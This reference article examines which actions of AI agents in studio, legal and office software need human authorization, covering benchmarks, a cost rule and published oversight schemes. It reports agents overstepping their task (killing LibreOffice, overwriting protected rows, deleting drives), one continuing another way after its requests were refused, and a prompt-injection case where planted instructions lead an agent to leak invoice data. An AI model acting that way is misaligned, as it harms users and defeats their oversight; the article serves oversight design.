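# Which actions of AI agents should require human authorization in audio and video production, legal filing and enterprise operations

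## How do agents act inside studio, legal and office software?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions in software. While a chatbot can only give advice about an overdue bill, an agent can open the accounting program, find the bill and send the customer a reminder. People now connect agents to recording software, to the systems law offices use to track cases and deadlines, and to company mail, spreadsheets and databases. A wrong action can erase a recording or bind a client, so someone has to decide which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval first.

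An agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, usually called a harness, gives the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model outputs a request for an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs its next request. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the harness stops it.

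### Tool calls and computer use

An agent can operate a program through tool calls or computer use. In a tool call, the model names a function that the program offers and fills in the values, for instance "set tempo, 118". In computer use, the model receives a screenshot and responds with clicks and keystrokes.

Ableton Live is a digital audio workstation (DAW), software for recording, editing and mixing sound. Siddharth Ahuja, an independent developer, wrote an MCP server for it. An MCP server is a connector that offers a program's functions to an agent as tools, using an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. MCP Directory's *Ableton MCP Server* (2026) describes a small script that runs inside Live and listens for commands, and a second program that runs outside Live, next to the desktop application where the producer types. When the producer asks for a faster tempo, the model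 issues a tool call. The outer program turns the call into a short structured message and passes it to the script, which changes the tempo and sends back a status and a result.

Through this connector, an agent can read session information, create tracks, write notes, load instruments and effects, start playback and lay out a whole song. It cannot export audio, because the connector has no tool for that, and it reads notes from existing clips poorly. Whoever writes a connector decides what an agent can do through it.

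Many office programs offer no connector, so an agent has to operate them through the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a computer-use test from Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, includes a task in which the agent submits an expense claim through a legacy reimbursement portal called ExpenseFlow. The agent reads the policy document for account codes, finds the right amount among messy receipts, checks it against email and bank records, and gets the employee's details from an earlier report. It then fills in the forms and submits them. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes what the claim should contain. The agent sees all this as a series of screenshots, with a three-second pause after each action.

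A screenshot can be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. In a hotel-booking task from the same test, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page, and agents click where its close button was a moment earlier. A click also carries much less information than a tool call. "Set tempo, 118" specifies the change, whereas a click at a point on the screen might open a menu or submit a claim, and only the screenshot shows which. Any check placed in front of an agent's actions therefore needs the screenshot to tell what a click will do.

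In practice, agents mix the routes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for long tasks, sends its clicks and keystrokes through an MCP server while another part of the system runs typed commands on the same machine. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, put 78% of its effort into code, program interfaces and files, even though they had designed the test around the screen. On a purchase-order task, it edited the spreadsheet file directly instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a protected row. A safeguard in a program's visible interface, such as a warning box or a locked cell, may therefore never take effect.

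### Whose decision was it?

By either route, the agent usually works with its user's credentials. It controls the copy of Live that the producer has open, or a browser in which the office manager has already logged in, and a claim it submits is recorded as the employee's own. The action carries very little information to show otherwise. According to MCP Directory, a message in the Ableton connector consists of a command type and optional parameters, with no field for who made the decision. Live receives the same message whether the producer asked for 118 beats per minute or the model picked the number. If a company gives an agent its own account, the logs will separate the agent's actions from the employee's, but they still won't show whether any person decided that the action should happen.

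For that reason it helps to keep apart some words that everyday speech runs together.

Permission is what the agent's account technically lets it do. If a bookkeeper's login can send every invoice in the ledger, an agent using that login has permission to send them all. Authorization is a decision, by a person entitled to make it, that an action may be taken, as when the lawyer responsible for a case decides that a motion should be filed. An agent can easily have permission without authorization. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a run in which an agent met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly killed the LibreOffice office suite and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. The machine permitted every step, though nothing in the task called for them. This is called overreach, an action outside the task the agent was given.

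A person can authorize an agent's actions in advance through a standing rule, or just before they happen through an approval. A standing rule sets a whole class of actions to allow, ask or never. A producer might let an agent rename tracks freely, require it to ask before deleting a recording, and forbid it to publish anything. An approval covers one specific action. For example, a bookkeeper sees an invoice, with its amount and addressee, and agrees to send it.

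Confirmation is when the agent chooses to ask the user before acting, for example when it finds two addresses for a client and asks which is current. People easily confuse it with approval because both appear as a question on the screen, but confirmation happens only if the model judges it necessary. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, describes both. Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions "where appropriate" but waits on consequential decisions, and the model judges which decisions are consequential. Separately, automated checks outside the model can pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the user may then have to review the action before it continues. For developers who use the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops instead.

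A reply to an agent's confirmation request counts as approval only if the request named the action and the person replying had the authority to approve it. A paralegal's reply of "looks fine" might therefore not count as approval.

### Reading, drafting and committing

A job that an agent does in software usually breaks into steps that read, steps that draft and steps that commit.

An agent's actions in this software can be reading, drafting or committing. When an agent inspects a mix, it only reads, listing the tracks, tempo and effects without changing the session. When it writes a motion, it drafts a document on the firm's drive, and even a document full of errors doesn't affect the case until somebody files or sends it. Sending an invoice is committing, because the customer can then pay, dispute or forward it even if the company deletes its own copy.

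Most jobs involve reading, drafting and committing. In the reimbursement task, the agent reads for a long stretch, drafts as it fills in the form, and commits when it clicks the button that submits the claim. Staging means preparing a change that has no effect until someone releases it, and an unsent form is a simple case. In another of the test's tasks, the instruction includes the stopping point. The agent has to choose a hotel suite and stop before the step where the user enters personal information. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published results, quotes this task among its examples.

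Some software separates drafts from final work more clearly than other software. An accounting program may keep a drafts folder. Through the Ableton connector, each edit takes effect immediately in the open session, so the work is only a draft if an untouched copy exists. The connector's instructions advise saving before any extensive experiment. The connector happens to lack an export tool, which leaves the last step, exporting, to the producer, but an agent that also had computer use could open Live's export menu itself.

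Steps that look like preparation can also do damage. Yuan and colleagues observed an agent gathering material for an audio mix. It noted that the machine had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. Even a commitment that the user requested can go wrong because of what it contains. Another agent published a software project to GitLab, a code-sharing service, and exposed a secret access key in one of the files. A useful authorization request would have mentioned the key, since the user already wanted the project published.

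One reason to sort steps this way is that an agent can take hundreds of them in a single task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0*. Nobody can give 318 considered approvals for an expense claim, but a person can properly review the few steps that commit to something if someone has identified them beforehand.

### How capable computer use is now

Anthropic released a trial version of computer use in 2024. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, still described computer use as outside the mainstream of how people work. The models have meanwhile improved quickly, though the rate depends heavily on the measure.

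*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks use email, banking, team chat, office suites, the audio workstation REAPER and the video editor Shotcut. Yuan and colleagues also name portals for visa applications and insurance claims, which are probably the closest in the set to court filing. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines full completion as the number of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints passed.

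Partial-credit and full-completion scores differ widely. An expense claim with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, 26 of them right and the amount wrong, earns 96% in partial credit and zero for full completion. The partial score gives some indication of how useful an agent's draft would be to a person who will finish it. Full completion is more relevant if nobody will check the claim before it is submitted. But it doesn't measure harm, since an agent that runs out of steps before submitting the claim is scored as a failure but has done no harm.

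When the test appeared in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older test, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Later results come from Steel.dev and *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page from Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark as a research partner.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
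|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% | Benchmark partner |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% | Benchmark partner |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Its maker, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Its maker |
| GPT-6 Astra | none listed | 72.6% | Its maker, on the subset that runs offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none listed | 69.2% | Its maker, on the subset that runs offline |
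| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |

These rows do not make a fair ranking, because a new release of the benchmark in August changed both tasks and grading, and companies choose their own settings. The two results for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort level differ by thirteen points in full completion, and Snorkel AI gives no reason. Its table lists the model twice at every effort level, which suggests two series of runs, perhaps on the two releases. The safest reading is that the best agents now finish between a third and just under half of these jobs without an error that the graders catch, compared with a fifth in June.

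Among models newer than Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol scores just below it, with a partial score of 70.5% that Steel.dev calculated from OpenAI's launch statement. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists four more: Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) and Gemini 4 Neon (18 November). None of these four appears in either table of *OSWorld 2.0* results. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a different version of the test, but does not say whether it counts full completions or partial credit. Comparing it with the 44.3% above could therefore wrongly suggest that performance has doubled.

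Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation on the offline subset, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents can also be set to take several actions before checking the screen again. With that setting on, Claude Opus 4.8 made about 482 tool calls in 103 turns, so a person watching would see four or five actions at a time.

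According to Yuan and colleagues, the agents that failed in June dropped constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Clicking the wrong thing contributed little to the failures. In an application for a visa document, weaker models submitted an incomplete form when they could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence. Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take longer than 163 minutes. These models date from last spring, and their successors may fail less often or in other ways.

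Tests closer to particular trades give similar results. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The leading model on Snorkel AI's test of legal workflows, Gemini 4 Argon, passes 46.0%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

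## What makes an action need a person's authorization?

An agent that gets many jobs wrong can still be useful where mistakes are cheap. If it misnames a track, the producer loses a few seconds. With the same error rate it could erase a day's footage or send one client's file to another, so the choice of when to ask depends on the action at least as much as on the agent. Six criteria cover most of what matters:

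- Undo: can someone reverse the action before it does harm?
- Outside reach: does it affect people outside the organization?
- Disclosure: does it show confidential material to someone who shouldn't see it?
- Binding effect: does it commit anyone legally or financially?
- Volume: how many items does it change?
- Scope: does it lie within the task that the user gave?

### Undoing an action in time

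Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, studied the effects of an agent's actions in phone apps. They first sorted actions by whether a user could reverse them at once, in several steps, or only with outside help. Twelve experts in their workshops found this too simple. Some messaging apps let a sender retract a message for only two minutes. A customer can easily cancel an order before it ships, but afterwards has to return the goods. Even a successful undo can leave traces, such as a confirmation email.

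Deleting backed-up files is usually harmless, but it is a hard case because the files must stay recoverable for longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of raw footage at a studio that backs up its drives every night. Last night's backup doesn't contain what the crew shot this morning. The backup service may also keep deleted files for only 30 days, while the editor may not open that folder for two months. One workshop participant accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app. She could presumably have changed it back in seconds, but she didn't notice at first, and the setting affected her learning for a long time. A backup is also weak protection if nobody has ever tried restoring from it, or if the agent can delete it too.

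People often disagree about how reversible an action is. Two trained annotators who classified recorded actions for Zhang and colleagues chose the same reversibility category 55.5% of the time, but they agreed 95% of the time on how much control a person should keep over the action. Part of the gap may be because reversibility had five categories and control had three. Still, it seems wise for an organization to write down in advance how it would undo each kind of action, and by when, so that nobody has to judge this from a prompt.

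### Outside reach and disclosure

Suppose an agent emails a client the wrong quote and someone recalls the message ten minutes later. If the client has already read it, the recall can remove the email from the inbox, but the client still knows the price. Workshop participants made the same point about sensitive information, which they said other people cannot "unsee".

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses a similar contrast to explain reversibility. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but an email to an external party is harder to reverse. In practice the two overlap, because moving a meeting with a client often sends the client a notice. So it's safer to judge an action by who will receive something than by what the software calls it.

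Disclosure needs its own test because an agent can disclose information without sending anything outside the company, for example by copying a salary spreadsheet into a folder that all staff can open. An agent can also send a customer a correct invoice without revealing anything the customer shouldn't know.

Sending a file to an approved recipient can also be a disclosure. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. The agent reads a vendor's note in which someone has planted instructions, and it follows them by copying raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may use email, and the file name looks ordinary. The request doesn't show that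 the file contains raw invoice rows or that the agent copied them because of the planted instructions. A person can judge this request only if it states where the file's contents came from.

### Binding effect, volume and scope

Payments and signatures bind someone. IMDA says contracts and sales are hard to reverse because they trigger further obligations. A less obvious case is an agent that needs the sound of rain, clicks "I agree" on a free sample library and downloads a recording. The agent spends no money and sends no message, but the studio may have agreed to credit the recordist or to keep the sound out of advertisements.

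Volume is easy to count when an agent renames 4,000 files, but harder when it edits one item that many others depend on. A single change to an invoice template alters every invoice sent afterwards, and a changed project tempo can shift a whole song. Volume should therefore be measured by the number of items affected, which may be far larger than the number edited. Even an action that affects many items doesn't always need a person's authorization. Adding a colour label to 4,000 files does little harm if one command can remove all the labels.

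The last criterion, scope, concerns whether anyone decided on the action more than how much harm it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents stayed within their permissions but did more than participants had asked. When one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

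Instructions usually specify a goal and leave the means open, so it is hard to judge which actions they cover. Suppose an editor tells an agent to free enough disk space for an export to finish, and the agent deletes old takes. The job clearly required deleting something, but the editor may have meant temporary files. Or suppose an agent sending an invoice notices an outdated phone number in the customer's record and corrects it, which is probably helpful but which nobody requested. The agent could instead mention the outdated number and leave the record unchanged, with almost no inconvenience to anyone.

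### A cost rule

The criteria identify what can go wrong, but they don't settle whether a question is worth a person's time. The following rule is this reference's own illustration of how to weigh the two, not a published standard. An agent should ask first when

**p × d × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, and d is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action. L is the loss that remains after any undo, and c is the cost of review and delay. L has to include losses to clients and other outsiders, or a company could count a leak of someone else's secrets as a small loss.

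The rule follows from comparing two expected costs. If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is p × L. If someone does, the expected cost is c for the review plus p × (1 − d) × L for the errors the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper exactly when p × d × L is larger than c.

This kind of reasoning is much older than language-model agents. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* discussed how to combine automated services with direct user control, using a program that helped people schedule meetings as the example. Later researchers credit Horvitz with using expected utility (the value of each possible result weighted by its probability) to decide when software should step in.

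All the numbers below are invented.

| Action | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the tracks in a session | 0.05 | 0.9 | $4 | $0.18 | $1 | Don't ask |
| Delete raw footage, no backup | 0.02 | 0.7 | $20,000 | $280 | $10 | Ask first |
| Delete raw footage, working backup | 0.02 | 0.7 | $50 | $0.70 | $10 | Don't ask |
| Email a client | 0.03 | 0.5 | $1,500 | $22.50 | $3 | Ask first |

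The agent is most likely to make a mistake when renaming tracks, but it clearly doesn't need authorization for that because a wrong name costs so little to fix. For the footage, the answer depends on the backup. With the same p, d and c, authorization becomes worthwhile once L passes about $714. If a failed restore means the full $20,000 loss, L passes that threshold when the backup fails more than about one time in thirty. A studio that has never tested its backup doesn't know which row of the table applies to it.

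Suppose the email's reviewer has stopped reading carefully and catches only one wrong email in twenty, so that d is 0.05. Then p × d × L drops to $2.25, which is below c, and asking is no longer worthwhile. But sending the email without review still has an expected loss of p × L, or $45. A low d is therefore a reason to improve the review or have a person write the email. It is also a realistic worry, since reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a conventional prompt.

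Reading is usually a small part of c. In the same study, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the interface, and even 39 seconds costs about 65 cents at $60 an hour. Waiting can cost much more. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person with limited time. The agent compares the cost of one more search with the fee and expected wait that a successful search would save. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of searches have failed. In one example, an agent that has already submitted its question keeps searching until five searches have failed.

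An agent can search for missing facts, such as a client's current address, but it can't find authorization by searching if nobody has made the decision yet. For example, the firm's files can't show that a partner approves of a letter the partner hasn't seen.

### Where the rule fails

Some losses are rare and very large, and nobody knows their odds. For an action that would cost $2 million if it went wrong, with d at 0.5 and c at $10, the rule is to ask whenever p is above 1 in 100,000. A company that has watched its agent do this 300 times without a mistake can be reasonably confident only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. Even thousands more successes wouldn't show whether p is below 1 in 100,000. When L is this large, it makes more sense to ask regardless of p.

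The rule also goes wrong when applied to small actions one at a time. Suppose an agent corrects the spelling of 4,000 client names, and for each correction p × d × L is 10 cents and c is $1. Asking about any single correction isn't worthwhile, but reviewing all of them would prevent $400 of expected loss, and looking over one list might cost $20. Applying the rule to the whole batch solves this problem. The errors probably also share a cause, such as a wrong assumption about accented letters, so a reviewer who checks a sample may well find it.

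Batching doesn't help with the auditor's file, where steps that look harmless individually combine into something the user had forbidden. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. To catch it, someone has to compare the whole sequence with the original instruction. The estimate of p for the final email would not account for this, because it is based on how often emails to auditors go wrong.

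Finally, the law places some duties on a person, such as a lawyer's duty to sign a court filing, and these would remain even if the agent never made a mistake.

### Published schemes

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers to sort agent actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent takes them on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk, and the agent takes them with an operator's knowledge. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and the agent needs a person's explicit approval before taking them. AWS warns against treating every action alike, because that either slows routine work or lets a serious decision through unchecked.

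Taken literally, the "or" in the top tier would require approval for an email that reads "received, thanks", since nobody can unsend it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that irreversible actions always warrant approval, and includes sending emails among its examples. Under the cost rule, most one-line acknowledgements would go out unreviewed, because L is tiny. The guide's other tests fit the rule better, because p is higher when the agent has low confidence about what the user wants or hasn't taken the action before in that setting.

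A second AWS source, Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), is guidance for interface designers. It distinguishes simple authorization, for changes such as adding a tag to a cloud server, from additional confirmation, for changes such as deleting a resource. The user therefore has to click before the assistant adds a tag, whereas the other scheme would put such a low-risk, reversible change in its autonomous tier. The two probably differ because Cloudscape describes an assistant in conversation with a user, who is already there to click.

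Singapore's scheme covers more of the six criteria. The minister for digital development announced it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published a revised version in May. Compliance is voluntary, though organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. IMDA suggests human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

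- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and sent communications
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work
- limits that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a chosen amount

Unusual behaviour is similar to the scope criterion, which AWS's tiers leave out. The framework also includes an example from Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The user who filed the ticket confirms the proposed fix, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such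 as updates to the list of categories in the company's accounts, the agent prepares a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

Dayos treats everything in its lowest tier, including access requests, as fully reversible. This seems doubtful for access requests, because an administrator can withdraw someone's access to a folder, but the person may already have read what was in it. The company puts "permission modifications" in its highest tier, so it presumably means something narrower by an access request, but the example shows how easy it is to overlook a disclosure that can't be undone when the setting that allowed it can be.

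In 2024, before most people had used an agent, Zhang and colleagues sorted the effects of actions in phone apps into ten broad categories, including effects on other users, reversibility, and whether repeating an action changes the result. Fifteen participants recorded actions that they wouldn't want an agent to take on its own. Annotators then rated an action's impact as minimal if they would let it run automatically, moderate if they would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and significant if they would want to do it themselves, as with deleting an account that nobody could restore. Of the 209 usable recordings, they rated 26.8% minimal, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant.

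The best model tested, a version of GPT-4, matched the human rating 58% of the time. The models often rated harmless actions too high, and one treated clearing an empty calculator history as significant. Those models are long out of date, but the three levels are still useful, particularly the top one, because AWS's tiers don't include a level for actions that a person should carry out personally.

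### The case against asking often

When agents ask for approval of everything that isn't plainly trivial, people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge. For example, a prompt might show a short command that starts a script, and a user who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

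Asking users for approval more often can therefore protect them less. After twenty prompts, a user may click "always allow", which turns approval of one action into a standing rule for a whole class of actions that nobody has considered together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as silently widening what the user trusts. Even repeated individual approvals may mean little, since *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests they can reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work.

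Frequent questions also cancel out the benefit of having an agent. One study participant in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

But the same study shows what goes wrong when agents ask too rarely. Seven of its eight interviewees disliked checking only at the end, because by then an early mistake had spoiled everything after it. Zhou and colleagues observed that people noticed the result was wrong, searched the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The longer an agent runs unchecked, the longer the search and the redoing take. The researchers built a model from this that places checks where they minimize the user's total expected time. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, checks placed this way cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single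 check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

The model measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, so it can help decide when an editor should look at a half-finished image, but not whether an agent may send it to the client. Still, it suggests that when the agent asks questions matters more than how many it asks.

The case against asking often is mostly right, and agents should ask less about things that don't matter. An organization can also change an action so that it no longer needs approval. If the agent moves old takes to a holding folder for 60 days instead of deleting them, L falls to almost nothing and nobody has to approve each take. The remaining questions can then be more informative. Both *Let the Agent Do It?* and Cloudscape recommend showing users whether they can reverse an action, and asking for firmer confirmation when they can't.

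Software could also ask only when a particular action looks risky. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* called this the only approach claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, and reported that no product had adopted it. Singapore's framework, from the same month, describes a similar feature in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. A developer can permanently approve a kind of command, but CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a later command of that kind looks suspicious, for instance because it also writes an unexpected file. This still depends on the software recognizing which commands are suspicious.

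### Four outcomes

AWS's tiers include one in which the agent acts and tells someone. Zhang and colleagues' levels include one in which the agent leaves the action to a person. Combining the two schemes gives four possible outcomes for any action.

| Outcome | What the agent does | What a person does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Takes the action and logs it | Nothing at the time | The action stands |
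| Proceed and report | Takes the action and promptly tells a named person | Reads the report and reverses any mistake | The action stands |
| Ask first | Prepares the exact action and waits | Approves, changes or refuses it | Nothing happens |
| Person only | May prepare the action but can't take it | Checks the work and takes the action | Nothing happens |

In a standing rule, the first two outcomes are forms of "allow", "ask first" is "ask", and "person only" is "never". A report has to arrive while someone can still undo the action. If an action is waiting for approval and nobody replies, the agent should treat that as a refusal. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when its approvers can't be reached, and AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

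"Ask first" and "person only" may both end with a person clicking a button, but they differ in who carries out the action. Under "ask first", the agent does, and the person may spend only ten seconds approving it. Under "person only", the person opens the document or the list of recordings and carries out the action themselves. "Person only" suits actions that the law reserves to someone, and actions where a quick approval would miss too many mistakes given how large the loss could be.

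The first criteria to apply are scope and legal duty. If an action lies outside the task, the agent asks, even if the action looks harmless. If the law or the organization reserves the action for a person, the agent only prepares it. For all other actions, the remaining criteria and the cost rule determine which should wait for authorization. An action that needn't wait falls under "proceed and report" if a mistake would matter but someone could still reverse it if told soon enough. Deleting footage that has a tested backup is one example, but if the backup stops working, the deletion falls under "ask first".

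## Which actions in audio and video production should wait for a person?

Most audio and video editing is non-destructive. The editing program leaves the original recordings untouched and saves each edit as an instruction in a project file, such as playing a recording from its twelfth second to its thirtieth, fading it in, or lowering it by 3 decibels. When an editor cuts a sentence from an interview, the sentence stays in the recording and the editor can restore it later.

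An agent can trim, fade and rearrange clips with little risk if it works in a copy of the project. It should wait for a person's approval before doing anything that would change or delete recordings, lose the edit itself, or send the result outside the studio.

### Where non-destructive editing stops

An editor might ask an agent to remove hiss from an interview. The agent can add a noise-reduction effect that the program applies during playback, which anyone can switch off later. Or it can process the recording in a waveform editor and save the result over the original file. If the processing also dulled the speaker's voice, the editor can recover the original sound only from another copy of the file.

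Rendering, which turns a project into a finished sound or video file, carries a similar risk. Suppose a client approves "mix_v3" on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent exports a new mix under the same name. This overwrites the approved version, and the project may no longer reproduce it because the settings have changed. An agent that always exports under a new name avoids the problem and doesn't need to ask.

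Moving recordings leaves them intact but can break every project that uses them, because a project finds its media by location and name. The editor can usually fix this by pointing the program to the new folder. This is harder when a camera reuses file names. A shoot with six memory cards may have six different clips called C0001, and an editor who reconnects them by name alone can end up with the wrong shot in the film.

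Some commands inside the project also discard choices. *ableton mcp2*, an entry in Glama's directory of MCP servers, describes an Ableton connector with more than 200 tools, including one that flattens tracks. Flattening replaces an instrument and its notes with the audio they produced, so the producer can't correct a wrong note later without undoing the step or opening an earlier copy.

### The lost season of *The Challenge Sverige*

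Non-destructive editing leaves the original recordings unchanged, but the edit itself can still be lost, so it needs separate protection. In October 2026 the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition that the broadcaster TV4 had planned to premiere on 22 November.

Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the edit, and that the agent had permanently deleted the project. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, reported the claim on 14 October, along with TV4's reply that a "technical breakdown" had forced a delay and that the broadcaster didn't know of any AI involvement. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Ålandstidningen's *Tekniskt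 haveri* (2026) reports that large parts of the programme were deleted, which may or may not mean all of it.

TV4's account then changed. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* gives the fullest timeline. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that no AI agent had acted on its own, that most production companies now use AI, and that the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported the same denial five days later.

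The cause has not been established. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, TV4 was investigating its own supplier, and none of these reports includes a server log or identifies the command that removed the files. Human error and an agent could both have contributed, for example if someone gave an agent access to the wrong folder, but TV4 denied in its final statement that AI was involved.

Deleting a finished edit should wait for a person, even when a backup seems to exist. The cause of the loss in this case is unknown, but someone or some program had permission to delete the finished edit, and the backup didn't work. The raw footage survived, so a rule protecting only the camera originals would not have prevented the loss. Suppose the lost work came to 300 days at $500 a day, or $150,000, which is an invented but probably plausible figure. If a review costs $10 and catches 70% of wrong deletions,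 then under the cost rule an agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows an agent's error rate precisely enough to be sure it is below that.

### "Clean up this session"

Agents also delete things because an instruction was vague. A producer has a 40-track session with twelve muted tracks and types "clean up this session". The agent could interpret this as a request for any of three levels of cleanup.

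An agent can hide muted tracks without waiting for authorization, because the session sounds the same and the producer can show the tracks again with a click.

If the agent removes the twelve muted tracks from the project, the recordings stay on the disk, but the project loses the arrangement of the clips, the effects and the automation (recorded movements of a control, such as a slow fade). The producer may still need some of those tracks. One may hold the singer's alternative chorus. Another may be a silent kick drum that triggers a compressor on the bass, so removing it changes the mix. The agent should ask before removing the tracks unless it first saves a copy of the session under a new name. With that copy saved, it can remove them and report what it did, because the producer can get them back.

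The agent could also delete the recordings from the disk. Editing programs often offer a command for removing "unused" media, but unused usually means only that the current project doesn't play the file. An older version of the song might still use it, or a trailer that a colleague is editing. Once the agent has removed the twelve tracks, their recordings all count as "unused", so running the command would erase all twelve performances, even though each step looks like tidying. When a user clears clips from a session in Pro Tools, a widely used DAW, a single dialog box offers the choice of removing them from the session or deleting the files as well.

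Deleting files at this level saves very little in music production. An hour of studio-quality mono sound takes up about half a gigabyte, so twelve tracks of a four-minute song come to about 415 megabytes, or perhaps a cent's worth of disk. An hour of high-quality 4K video, however, can exceed 300 gigabytes, which gives a production company good reason to clear out old material. In that case, the agent can prepare a list of files to delete, with the projects that use each one, for someone to approve.

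The most sensible default is for an agent to make only the changes needed to do what the producer asked, and to suggest any others. fls-pilot, a connector for the digital audio workstation FL Studio, builds this default into its Project Organizer workflow, which plans naming, colours, grouping and routing. The connector does not perform destructive deletions.

Tom's Hardware's *Google's agentic AI wipes user's entire hard drive without permission* describes a case outside audio and video production in which a user's vague request to clear a cache led an agent to erase the contents of a drive. Recovery software could not restore any image, video or other media files. The user later advised others to be careful with "turbo mode", which lets the agent run commands without asking.

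Watching the agent work is poor protection against this. TechRadar mentions a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a person who noticed after five seconds would already have lost over 2,000 files.

### What the undo command can reach

Undo in an editing program covers changes to the open project. It generally can't restore a file that was deleted from the disk outside the program, and in Ableton Live the undo history disappears when the producer closes the project. Whether undo covers an agent's changes depends on how the agent made them.

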